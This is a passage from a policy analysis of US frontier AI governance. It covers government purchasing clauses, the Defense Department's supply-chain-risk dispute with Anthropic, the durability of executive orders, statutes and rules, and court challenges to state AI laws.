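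In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still can. If a catastrophe would leave $9.5 trillion of damage unpaid, and there were 100 small accidents for every catastrophe, courts would have to add $95 billion to the damages for each accident.

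Courts could not award anything like that under present law. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. An accident that caused $1 million in harm would therefore seldom support more than about $9 million in punitive damages. Legislators could try to narrow the gap by setting large statutory penalties for near misses or by requiring developers to carry insurance, but either would require a new law.

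## Government purchasing conditions

An agency can attach safety requirements to its own contracts without a new law, and a developer that refuses them loses the sale. If the developer accepts the requirements and then breaks them, the agency can suspend its use of the product or end the contract. If the developer knowingly claims payment while hiding a breach, the Justice Department can sue it under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and gives whistleblowers a share of any money recovered.

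Most sellers have little chance to bargain. Many agencies buy software through catalogue contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA can add a clause to all of these contracts through a "mass modification". When it proposed adding an AI clause this way in March 2026, the law firm Bradley (2026) advised sellers that they would have 60 days to accept and should negotiate any exceptions before accepting.

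A purchasing clause legally covers only what the government buys, but it can have a wider effect if changing a product for every customer is cheaper than maintaining a separate government version. Training a second frontier model is very expensive, but a developer can apply different usage rules to one customer without that expense. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a line of Anthropic models for national security work that has fewer restrictions than the commercial version, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A condition on how a developer trains a model or protects its weights would therefore probably have a wider effect than a condition on what the model may answer.

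### Evidence that purchasing conditions spread

Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied this kind of spread in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014). In the 2000s, some California cities began to require that new municipal buildings meet LEED, a private standard for green construction. The rules did not apply to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel matched these cities with similar ones without a rule and compared what private developers built. Developers in the cities with a rule registered more buildings for LEED, and more local building professionals obtained LEED accreditation.

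Cities that adopt green rules may simply have greener residents and developers. Matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it, so Simcoe and Toffel also used instrumental variables, a method that uses policy variation unrelated to local tastes. They argue that developers were waiting for specialists, who were waiting for customers, and that city contracts gave the specialists their first work. Government contracts could do the same for independent auditors of AI models, who are also scarce. But LEED was already a detailed standard with an organisation to certify buildings, and frontier AI safety has no equivalent.

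A purchasing condition can keep affecting companies after it stops applying to them. A 1965 executive order required federal contractors to take steps to recruit minority workers. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller compared workplaces that became contractors, or stopped being contractors, at different times. Five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the rule stopped applying to the workplace.

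Miller argues that this happened partly because the rule led employers to find better ways of screening applicants, which remained useful afterwards. Companies choose whether to seek government work, so the comparison is valid only if the timing of contracts is unrelated to other changes in hiring. The result may apply to only some AI safeguards. A developer that has paid for a secure test environment has little reason to dismantle it when a contract ends, but it would have good reason to drop a safeguard that costs money by delaying each new model.

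Federal cybersecurity clauses are a closer parallel to AI safety rules, but the evidence on them is more about whether contractors complied than whether security improved. From the end of 2017, defence contractors that held sensitive unclassified information had to meet NIST security controls, and the Department of Defense mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the controls. The department then developed a certification programme that requires outside assessments for many contractors. It began phasing the programme into contracts in November 2025, almost eight years after the original deadline. Some enforcement came through whistleblowers. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to the government.

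Buyers can ignore the rules too. Federal agencies are supposed to use cloud services that have passed a common security review called FedRAMP. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed sometimes used services that had not. Both audits are good evidence that a clause achieves less when nobody inspects the work, but neither compared break-ins at companies with and without the requirements, so they cannot show whether the clauses made anyone safer.

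### The federal AI clause, from March to October

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In April 2025, it replaced a Biden administration memo on buying AI with M-25-22, which instructs agencies to favour American AI, avoid dependence on a single supplier and stop suppliers from training public models on the government's nonpublic data without consent. That July, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A December 2025 memo, M-26-04, directed agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

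GSA tried to turn these policies into a standard clause. It released drafts on March 6 and June 17, 2026, and a final text at the end of September, which took effect on October 19. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the most demanding version.

| Subject | March draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates | June draft kept the 72-hour deadline; October text also sets 72 hours for reporting a material violation of the clause |
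| Government data | Government owns all inputs and outputs; no training on them for other customers | October text lets hosting and support companies handle the data where the work requires it |
| Origin | Only American AI, with no foreign components | June draft asked contractors to "maximize" American models; October text eased the rules for fully open models |
| "Unbiased" output | Model must be neutral and must not favour "ideological dogmas" | October text asks for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
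| Refusals | Model must not refuse a request because of the supplier's own policies | June draft removed this |
| Weakened safeguards | Tell the government within seven days | October text kept this |
| Suspension | Government can stop using the model until the supplier fixes the problem | October text lets the government stop at any time |

Companies won many of these changes. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counted more than 75 comments on the June draft. Nvidia objected that companies that publish open models may never handle government data and could not carry out duties designed for contractors. Palantir, which supplies software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and wanted GSA to withdraw the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government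 Procurement, an association of government suppliers, also opposed the draft, arguing in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors cannot guarantee that a model is neutral.

GSA accepted part of this. Contractors no longer have to pass down the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose makers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that models released with only their weights did not get the same exception. GSA also set a cap of 25 percent of the affected order's value on what a contractor must pay towards removing a system after a termination for cause.

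Civil liberties groups as well as companies criticized the neutrality requirement. The final text drops the list of principles, but contractors must still supply documents about them on request, and the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could still label content they disliked as ideological and drop the supplier. The requirement is hard to check because two inspectors could easily disagree about whether an answer is ideological.

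The clause is also easy to withdraw. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulations that it can apply before completing a formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley expects that rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*), but GSA has not given a date. Until then, GSA can rescind the clause without public comment. Contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts, so coverage may be uneven at first.

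### How little of the clause concerns frontier safety

Almost all of the clause protects the government's data and its interests as a customer. It does not require a developer to assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights or test for dangerous abilities before release. The March draft defined an incident by reference to a 2014 information security law, so a supplier would have to report a data breach but not the discovery that its model could help someone design a pathogen.

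The most relevant duty would require suppliers to tell agencies about weakened safeguards, which a developer might otherwise not disclose. The seven-day deadline is shorter than the 30 days that California's SB 53 allows for publishing changes to a safety framework. But the supplier can give notice after making the change, and it has to tell only the government. The government can also run its own safety tests and stop using a model that fails, but the developer can keep selling that model to everyone else. A clause that limited purchases to models tested under Executive Order 14409 would do more for frontier safety, because it would give developers a commercial reason to join a process that is now voluntary.

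The ban on refusals would have worked against safety. The March draft gave the government a licence to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and overrode the supplier's policies. The draft did not require retraining, so a model could have kept any caution it had learned in training, but the developer could not have enforced a usage policy stricter than the law. According to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), the June draft removed the ban and limited the licence to the purpose of each contract.

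### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, made a similar demand of Anthropic and did not drop it. The California court's order gives the fullest account of the dispute.

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

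That autumn Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a promise to keep surveillance within the law was not enough, because AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

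The department argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a lawful weapon, and that a supplier should have no veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If so, that would be a serious defect in a military product, because a commander in combat cannot wait for a supplier to answer. But the department could have avoided that problem by buying a different model.

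Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the department's partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

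Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the formal supply chain risk designation, dated March 3, was the first applied to an American company.

### Two courts and two statutes

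The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One, a 2010 law, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also lets the government exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic challenged its designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

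In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond. She also found that the 2010 statute did not authorise the designation or allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was arguing only that it could not trust Anthropic.

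Michael's own emails weakened that argument. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei about the contract language, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive cybersecurity work. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company and did not really fear sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to pause the second designation because it considered the military's control over its AI supply during a war more important than one company's financial losses, MeriTalk reported. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a security risk the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case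 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

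The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. Together they would let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, but not cut Anthropic off from the rest of the economy. The government had already retreated on the second point by telling the California court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

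Neither ruling prevents the department from insisting on "any lawful use" in future contracts. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic agreed. At the appeal hearing in May, the company's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Whoever runs a buying agency can therefore use its purchasing power to loosen a developer's safety limits as easily as to tighten them.

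Competition among developers makes it easier for a government buyer to loosen limits on how it uses AI, because only one capable developer has to agree. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. A statute prohibiting certain uses would bind the department whichever developer it chose, but a gridlocked Congress is unlikely to pass one. People who support Anthropic's limits might object if a private company used the same power to refuse something they considered necessary.

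### State purchasing rules

States can set their own purchasing conditions, and they have more legal freedom as buyers than as regulators. The Supreme Court generally exempts a state from the dormant commerce clause when it acts as a buyer in a market. The same reasoning can protect a purchasing condition from preemption if the state is managing its own contracts, as the Court held in a 1993 case about the clean-up of Boston Harbor. But in 1986 the Court struck down a Wisconsin law against buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was trying to punish their conduct elsewhere. California would therefore have a stronger legal case for requiring secure testing of the models it buys than for boycotting every developer whose general practices it disliked.

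President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws called for a federal law that would preempt many state rules but exempt states' own purchasing and use of AI.

California has gone further than most states. In 2023 Governor Newsom ordered agencies to write guidelines for buying generative AI, and the state published them in March 2024. Suppliers must disclose any generative AI in their products or services, and state officials must assess its risks before buying. In March 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to develop certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also provides for a separate state review when the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk, so California agencies could keep buying from a company that the federal government had excluded.

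Other states have mostly set conditions on where AI products come from and how they handle data. Texas, New York and Virginia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Local governments, which have less bargaining power, have begun to share contract language through the GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023. Suppliers use the coalition's standard form to describe how they trained and tested a system. These rules mostly address discrimination, privacy and foreign access to data rather than catastrophic risk. A state could add frontier safety terms without passing a law, for example by buying only from developers that accept an outside audit.

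### How much leverage the government has

The Defense Department's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. When the dispute peaked in February 2026, that was about 0.7 percent of the company's annualized revenue of about $14 billion. By April, annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, and the share had fallen to about a third of 1 percent. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered civilian agencies a year's access for $1 per agency, presumably to win users and later sales.

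At the February rate, a condition that reduced Anthropic's sales to other customers by 1 percent would have cost the company $140 million a year, more than the agreement's maximum value. A developer in that position would reject the condition or build a separate government version. It might still accept cheaper duties, such as extra security tests or incident reports, especially if they also reassured private customers. Government business matters much more to Palantir, which earns about half its revenue from governments, but Palantir does not train frontier models.

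The government's influence can extend beyond its direct spending. Anthropic's finance chief warned the California court that the designation and the ban on dealing with contractors could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, because many large businesses have defence contracts. The potential loss was many times the value of the agreement, yet Anthropic still refused to drop its limits. This threat also had the weakest legal basis of any part of the government's action. If Lin's ruling survives, an agency that wants a frontier developer to change its practices will mostly have to rely on the value of its own purchases. That is enough to pay for modest safeguards but not for a delay in releasing a major model.

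## How long rules last, by the kind of body that made them

The 1965 executive order that made federal contractors recruit minority workers stayed in force for almost 60 years. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, in the same week that he revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had lasted less than 15 months. Any president, acting alone, could have revoked either order, so a rule's legal form affects how easily it can be undone but does not determine how long it lasts. Political scientists have studied how long rules last by tracking large numbers of orders, statutes, programmes and agencies through changes of government.

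### Measuring survival

Survival analysis uses the same event-history method as studies of how laws spread, except that the event is the end of a rule instead of its adoption. For example, a hypothetical rule with an 8 percent chance of repeal each year has about an even chance of lasting eight years, because 0.92 to the eighth power is 0.51. If a hostile government doubled the yearly chance of repeal to 16 percent, the rule's chance of lasting eight years would fall to about 25 percent. With a 4 percent yearly chance of repeal, it would be about 72 percent.

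Many rules are still in force when a study ends, so nobody knows how long they will last. Leaving them out would make rules look shorter-lived than they are, because the most durable rules are the most likely to be left out. Survival analysis includes them and counts the years they have lasted so far. It also allows the yearly chance of repeal to change over time, for instance when a new president takes office.

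### Executive orders

*Between Two Fires* tracked 2,951 non-ceremonial executive orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 33 percent of them and made substantive amendments to 11 percent. The average chance of revocation in any one year was 1.1 percent. At that rate, half of all orders would last more than 60 years.

The average is a poor guide to how long orders on disputed subjects last, because many orders deal with routine administration that no successor cares about. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The data in these studies end before then, so they may understate the current risk of revocation.

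In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) used survival analysis on executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found that politics helps explain which ones last. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in the data and reran the analysis. Their results were generally similar to Thrower's, but some depended heavily on which other factors the model included. Divided government, for example, could appear to make revocation more likely, less likely or neither. The most reliable result was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

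The same reanalysis shows that a count of revocations can be misleading. One order that President Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23 percent of the revocations in the original data. The White House called those orders obsolete or inactive, so hardly any policy changed.

### Statutes and programmes

Congress seldom repeals a major law. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) used newspapers and reference works to identify 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had recently taken power after a long time in the minority. They did not find that changes in members' views were enough to explain the repeals.

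According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), party unity and a long time in the minority reinforce each other in making repeal more likely. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades as the usual minority, the model implies that one standard deviation more party unity raised the probability of repeal by 208 percent, which would turn a 2 percent chance into about 6 percent. More unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Repeals were also less likely when the House and Senate were far apart, and more likely for tax laws and wartime laws.

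The Affordable Care Act shows how hard repeal can be. Congress held more than fifty votes on repealing it between 2013 and 2016. In 2017 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, and used budget reconciliation to avoid a filibuster, but their last attempt that summer failed by 51 votes to 49.

Congress can change what a law does without repealing it. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and found that programmes were more likely to shrink or end when the party make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had created them. A later Congress could similarly weaken or end enforcement of a safety statute by cutting the annual budget for its inspectors.

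These figures can't show how much longer statutes last than executive orders. The list of repeals doesn't include the number of major laws that Congress could have repealed, so it gives no yearly rate to compare with 1.1 percent. The studies do support the models of gridlock on one point, that a new president can be enough to end an order, while a major statute is usually in danger only after a larger shift in Congress.

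### Agencies and their rules

An agency's rules may not outlast the agency. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 62 percent of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. Agencies tend to survive longer if a statute created them and gives them some insulation from politicians. CAISI has neither advantage, because the Commerce Department set it up and could close it. New York's new AI office was at least created by statute.

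Agency rules often survive in altered form. *Dynamic Rulemaking*, by Wagner, West and colleagues, traced 183 rules and found that agencies had revised them 462 times, or about two and a half times each. The rules came from four programmes at the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Communications Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. The agencies had their own reasons to revise rules, apart from formal requirements to review them. The count does not show whether a revision weakened a rule or modernised it.

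Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can nullify an agency's rule with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Congress Reviewed*, 2025). The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. Presidents rarely sign away their own administration's rules, so the act matters most just after a change of party. Rules issued near the end of one Congress are much more vulnerable than others because the next Congress can still act on them.

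Congress used the Congressional Review Act once in 2001, 16 times in 2017 and 2018, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025. According to Ballotpedia (2025), Trump signed 38 of those 42 resolutions. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* notes that only 13 of the 22 resolutions in 2025 used the act in the traditional way, against rules from the last months of the Biden administration. The targets of the other nine included land-use plans and the waivers that had let California set its own vehicle emission standards.

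Federal agencies issue roughly 3,000 final rules a year, so the act has removed a tiny share of them. It mainly threatens important rules that an administration finishes late. An AI safety rule completed in 2027 would be much safer from removal than the same rule completed in the autumn of 2028, unless later Congresses stretch the act further.

### What helps a rule survive from the start

The political conditions under which a rule is made affect its chances of lasting unchanged, though not always in the same direction for executive orders and statutes. Thrower found that executive orders were less likely to be revoked if they were issued when Congress and the president were at odds. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that statutes were more likely to be amended if they were passed under divided government or when the House and Senate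 disagreed more.

Both results may be right. A president who fears a hostile Congress may write a milder order, which a successor has less reason to revoke. A statute that has to satisfy opposing parties is often a patchwork, and each party may try to change the parts it dislikes once it has the votes. The finding about orders is weaker because Lowande and Poznansky found it so sensitive to the choice of model. If Congress and President Trump agreed on an AI statute in 2027, it would probably be hard to repeal but likely to need or attract amendments.

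Orders that rest on a recent statute are also less likely to be revoked, as are orders whose effects are difficult to reverse. Lowande and Poznansky put an order in the second group if it involved the sale, movement or designation of government property or staff. Presidents revoked 21 percent of those orders, compared with 30 percent of the rest. The effects of such an order can outlast it. In 2015, Obama recalled some military equipment from local police, and by the time Trump revoked the order two years later, the Defense Department had destroyed much of the equipment. An AI order that pays for a secure laboratory, or publishes a test that other countries adopt, would leave more behind than one that only tells agencies to test models.

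On this evidence, the three state frontier laws started with good odds of lasting. They are statutes, and repeal in Congress tends to come after a party long out of power suddenly regains the majority. That is unlikely in these states, because Democrats have controlled both legislative chambers in California and Illinois for more than 20 years and in New York since 2019. However, the studies cover only federal rules, and state legislatures have no filibuster to protect an existing law. Continued control by one party may not protect a law either, since the party that passed a different AI law in Colorado also undid it.

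### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The president's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, directed four federal agencies to act against state AI laws. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of January 9, set up the task force under the attorney general. It lists the grounds for suits: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

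The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force. The order required it to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The second category matters for frontier safety because the California and New York laws mostly require disclosure. But the only state law the order singled out was Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

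The order also told Commerce to deny states with onerous laws the money they had left from a $42.45 billion broadband programme after paying for building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could require states to suspend such laws as a condition of discretionary grants.

A state could challenge the loss of its money in court. Congress controls federal spending, and an agency can add a condition to a grant only if a statute lets it. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that conditions on grants to states must be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the spending. An AI safety law probably has little to do with rural broadband. The threat can still deter a state that prefers to avoid the dispute, but it did not stop New York from enacting the RAISE Act later that December or Illinois from enacting SB 315 in July.

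### Why the order displaced no state law

The Constitution's supremacy clause gives the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties priority over state law. A president's policy is none of these. The Supreme Court applied the principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the convictions of some Mexican nationals to comply with an international judgment. The Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas, because no statute or treaty gave him the power to override state law.

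Executive Order 14365 also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state laws. The commission would need authority from Congress to do this, and no statute clearly extends its power over wire and radio communications to the safety of AI models. It lost a similar argument in 2019, when a federal appeals court held that it could not forbid states to impose net neutrality rules on internet providers after giving up its own authority to impose them.

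The administration therefore needs a court to strike down each state law, or Congress to preempt it. So far the more informative cases have come from a company, Elon Musk's xAI, the developer of Grok.

### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. Days before the law took effect in January 2026, xAI sued to block it. The company argued that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its property without compensation by exposing trade secrets to competitors.

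In March a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its supposed trade secrets too generally, and that the law required information about datasets, not the company's opinions of them. This was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, so the law could still be struck down. But it is the closest available test of a law like SB 53, because both laws regulate what developers disclose, not how they build their models.

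### The end of Colorado's original AI Act

Colorado's SB24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, went much further. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, healthcare and similar matters. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people of different races, sexes, ages or other protected groups. Organisations that used the systems had to assess their effects every year.

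Polis had doubts about the law from the beginning, and in 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued the state's attorney general. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes the company's claims under the First Amendment, the dormant commerce clause, due process and equal protection. xAI said it would have to redesign or retrain Grok to comply.

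The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, and the court granted the motion. Its complaint made only the equal protection argument. The department claimed that a developer could avoid liability for statistical differences between groups only by taking race and sex into account, which in hiring would mean discriminating against someone else. It also objected to the law's exemption for systems that increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

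The complaint included neither of the grounds named in the January memo, interstate commerce and preemption. The department may have left them out because it joined under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it intervene in equal protection cases. That is a simpler explanation than a low opinion of those arguments, which the department could raise in a suit of its own.

Colorado replaced its original AI act in May 2026, before it had come into force and before any court had decided whether it was constitutional. The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty of reasonable care and relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has affected a decision about them. It takes effect in January 2027.

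The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on Colorado's legislators, but it can't have been the main cause. They had been trying to rewrite the act for two years, and businesses had complained about its cost since before it passed. Democrats controlled the state throughout, so the theory that laws fall when their opponents gain power does not explain this case. The long delay between the act's passage and its start date gave opponents time to organise while nobody yet benefited from it. Illinois's audit requirement, which does not begin until 2028, has the same weakness.

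### The same attacks on a frontier safety law

Most of the arguments against Colorado's act would be weaker against a law that mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans.

| Legal attack | Colorado's original act | A frontier disclosure law such as SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant commerce clause | Developers might have had to retrain a model they sell nationwide | Developers can publish one document and leave the model unchanged |
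| First Amendment | Might have changed what a model says, and compelled disclosures | Compels developers to describe how they judge and manage risk |
| Equal protection | Covered statistical differences between groups, with an exemption for diversity | Does not classify anyone by race or sex |
| Vagueness | Depended on terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk" | Uses numbers to define the models and most catastrophic harms, but leaves other terms open |
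| Implied preemption | Not among xAI's claims | No federal statute regulates the same subject |

**Interstate commerce.** xAI argued that Colorado was regulating the whole country, because the act applied to any system that affected even one resident. Many state laws affect other states, and in its 2023 decision on pork the Supreme Court refused to treat that alone as unconstitutional. xAI also argued that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded the local benefit. A frontier developer would struggle to show this for SB 53, because the major companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Illinois's annual audits will cost more, which makes them more vulnerable to this argument, and a state law that forbade the release of a model would be more vulnerable still.

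**The First Amendment** is probably the most serious threat to the frontier laws. Courts usually let a government require a company to disclose plain facts about its product, but they are stricter when it makes the company express an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California found parts of two state laws likely to be unconstitutional for this reason. One made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The other made online services assess whether their designs might expose children to harmful content.

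A safety framework is partly a statement of opinion, because a developer has to explain which abilities it would consider dangerous and why. California could reply that a framework, like a chemical company's safety plan, concerns physical harm from a product rather than disputed speech, and that SB 53 does not tell developers what to conclude. California seems to have the better argument, but the children's law also concerned product design, and courts blocked it even though companies would have given their assessments to the state in confidence. Incident reports are legally safer because they are mostly factual. A court could strike down the framework requirement and leave the reports and whistleblower protections in place.

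The Justice Department's equal protection argument barely applies to the frontier laws. They distinguish between companies by revenue and computing power, but courts accept such economic distinctions if they have any rational basis. Large developers' greater ability to pay for compliance would be enough.

A challenge based on implied preemption would need an existing federal law to rely on, and Executive Order 14409 is not one. Export controls might conflict with a state law that required a developer to publish sensitive technical details, but SB 53 allows developers to remove information to protect national security. The challenge would be much stronger if Congress passed a federal framework, even one without an express preemption clause.

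Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. Few companies have both the legal standing and the motive. Only a handful of developers have to publish a framework, Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it. xAI is the most likely challenger, given its two earlier suits, and the federal task force could also sue on its own. The RAISE Act and most of SB 315 have not yet taken effect, so a challenge may come when developers start to bear the costs of complying.

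## Technical staff and expertise in each venue

A frontier AI law that survives legal challenges can still achieve little if nobody in the office enforcing it can tell a careful risk assessment from a poor one. Researchers rarely observe that skill directly, so they measure things that should produce it, such as staff, pay, time and money. With frontier AI, officials also need access to the models and, for some risks, to classified information about how attackers might use them.

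### Measuring capacity

The standard measure for state legislatures is political scientist Peverill Squire's index. It compares a legislature with Congress on members' pay, days in session and staff per member, and averages the three ratios. A state that paid its members half as much as Congress, met for half as many days and had a fifth as many staff per member would score 0.4. In *Measuring State Legislative Professionalism* (2007), Squire gave California 0.63, New York 0.48, Illinois 0.26 and New Hampshire 0.03. New Hampshire pays its members $100 a year. All three states with frontier AI laws scored above the average.

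A high score shows that legislators have time and help, but not that anyone on the staff understands machine learning. The score does predict how legislatures write laws. *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), by John Huber and Charles Shipan, compared state laws on health care for the poor. Where different parties held the legislature and the governorship, better-paid legislatures wrote longer and more detailed laws, while poorly paid ones left more to officials. The study did not measure whether the details were sound. Legislatures with few staff also copy more of their bills from other states.

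For agencies, the clearest findings concern speed. In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (2016), Alexander Bolton, Rachel Potter and Sharece Thrower found that the White House office that reviews federal rules took longer when it was short of staff and had a heavy workload. A small AI office would probably be slow to revise its rules too, a serious handicap when developers release new models every few months.

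### Whether expert judges decide better

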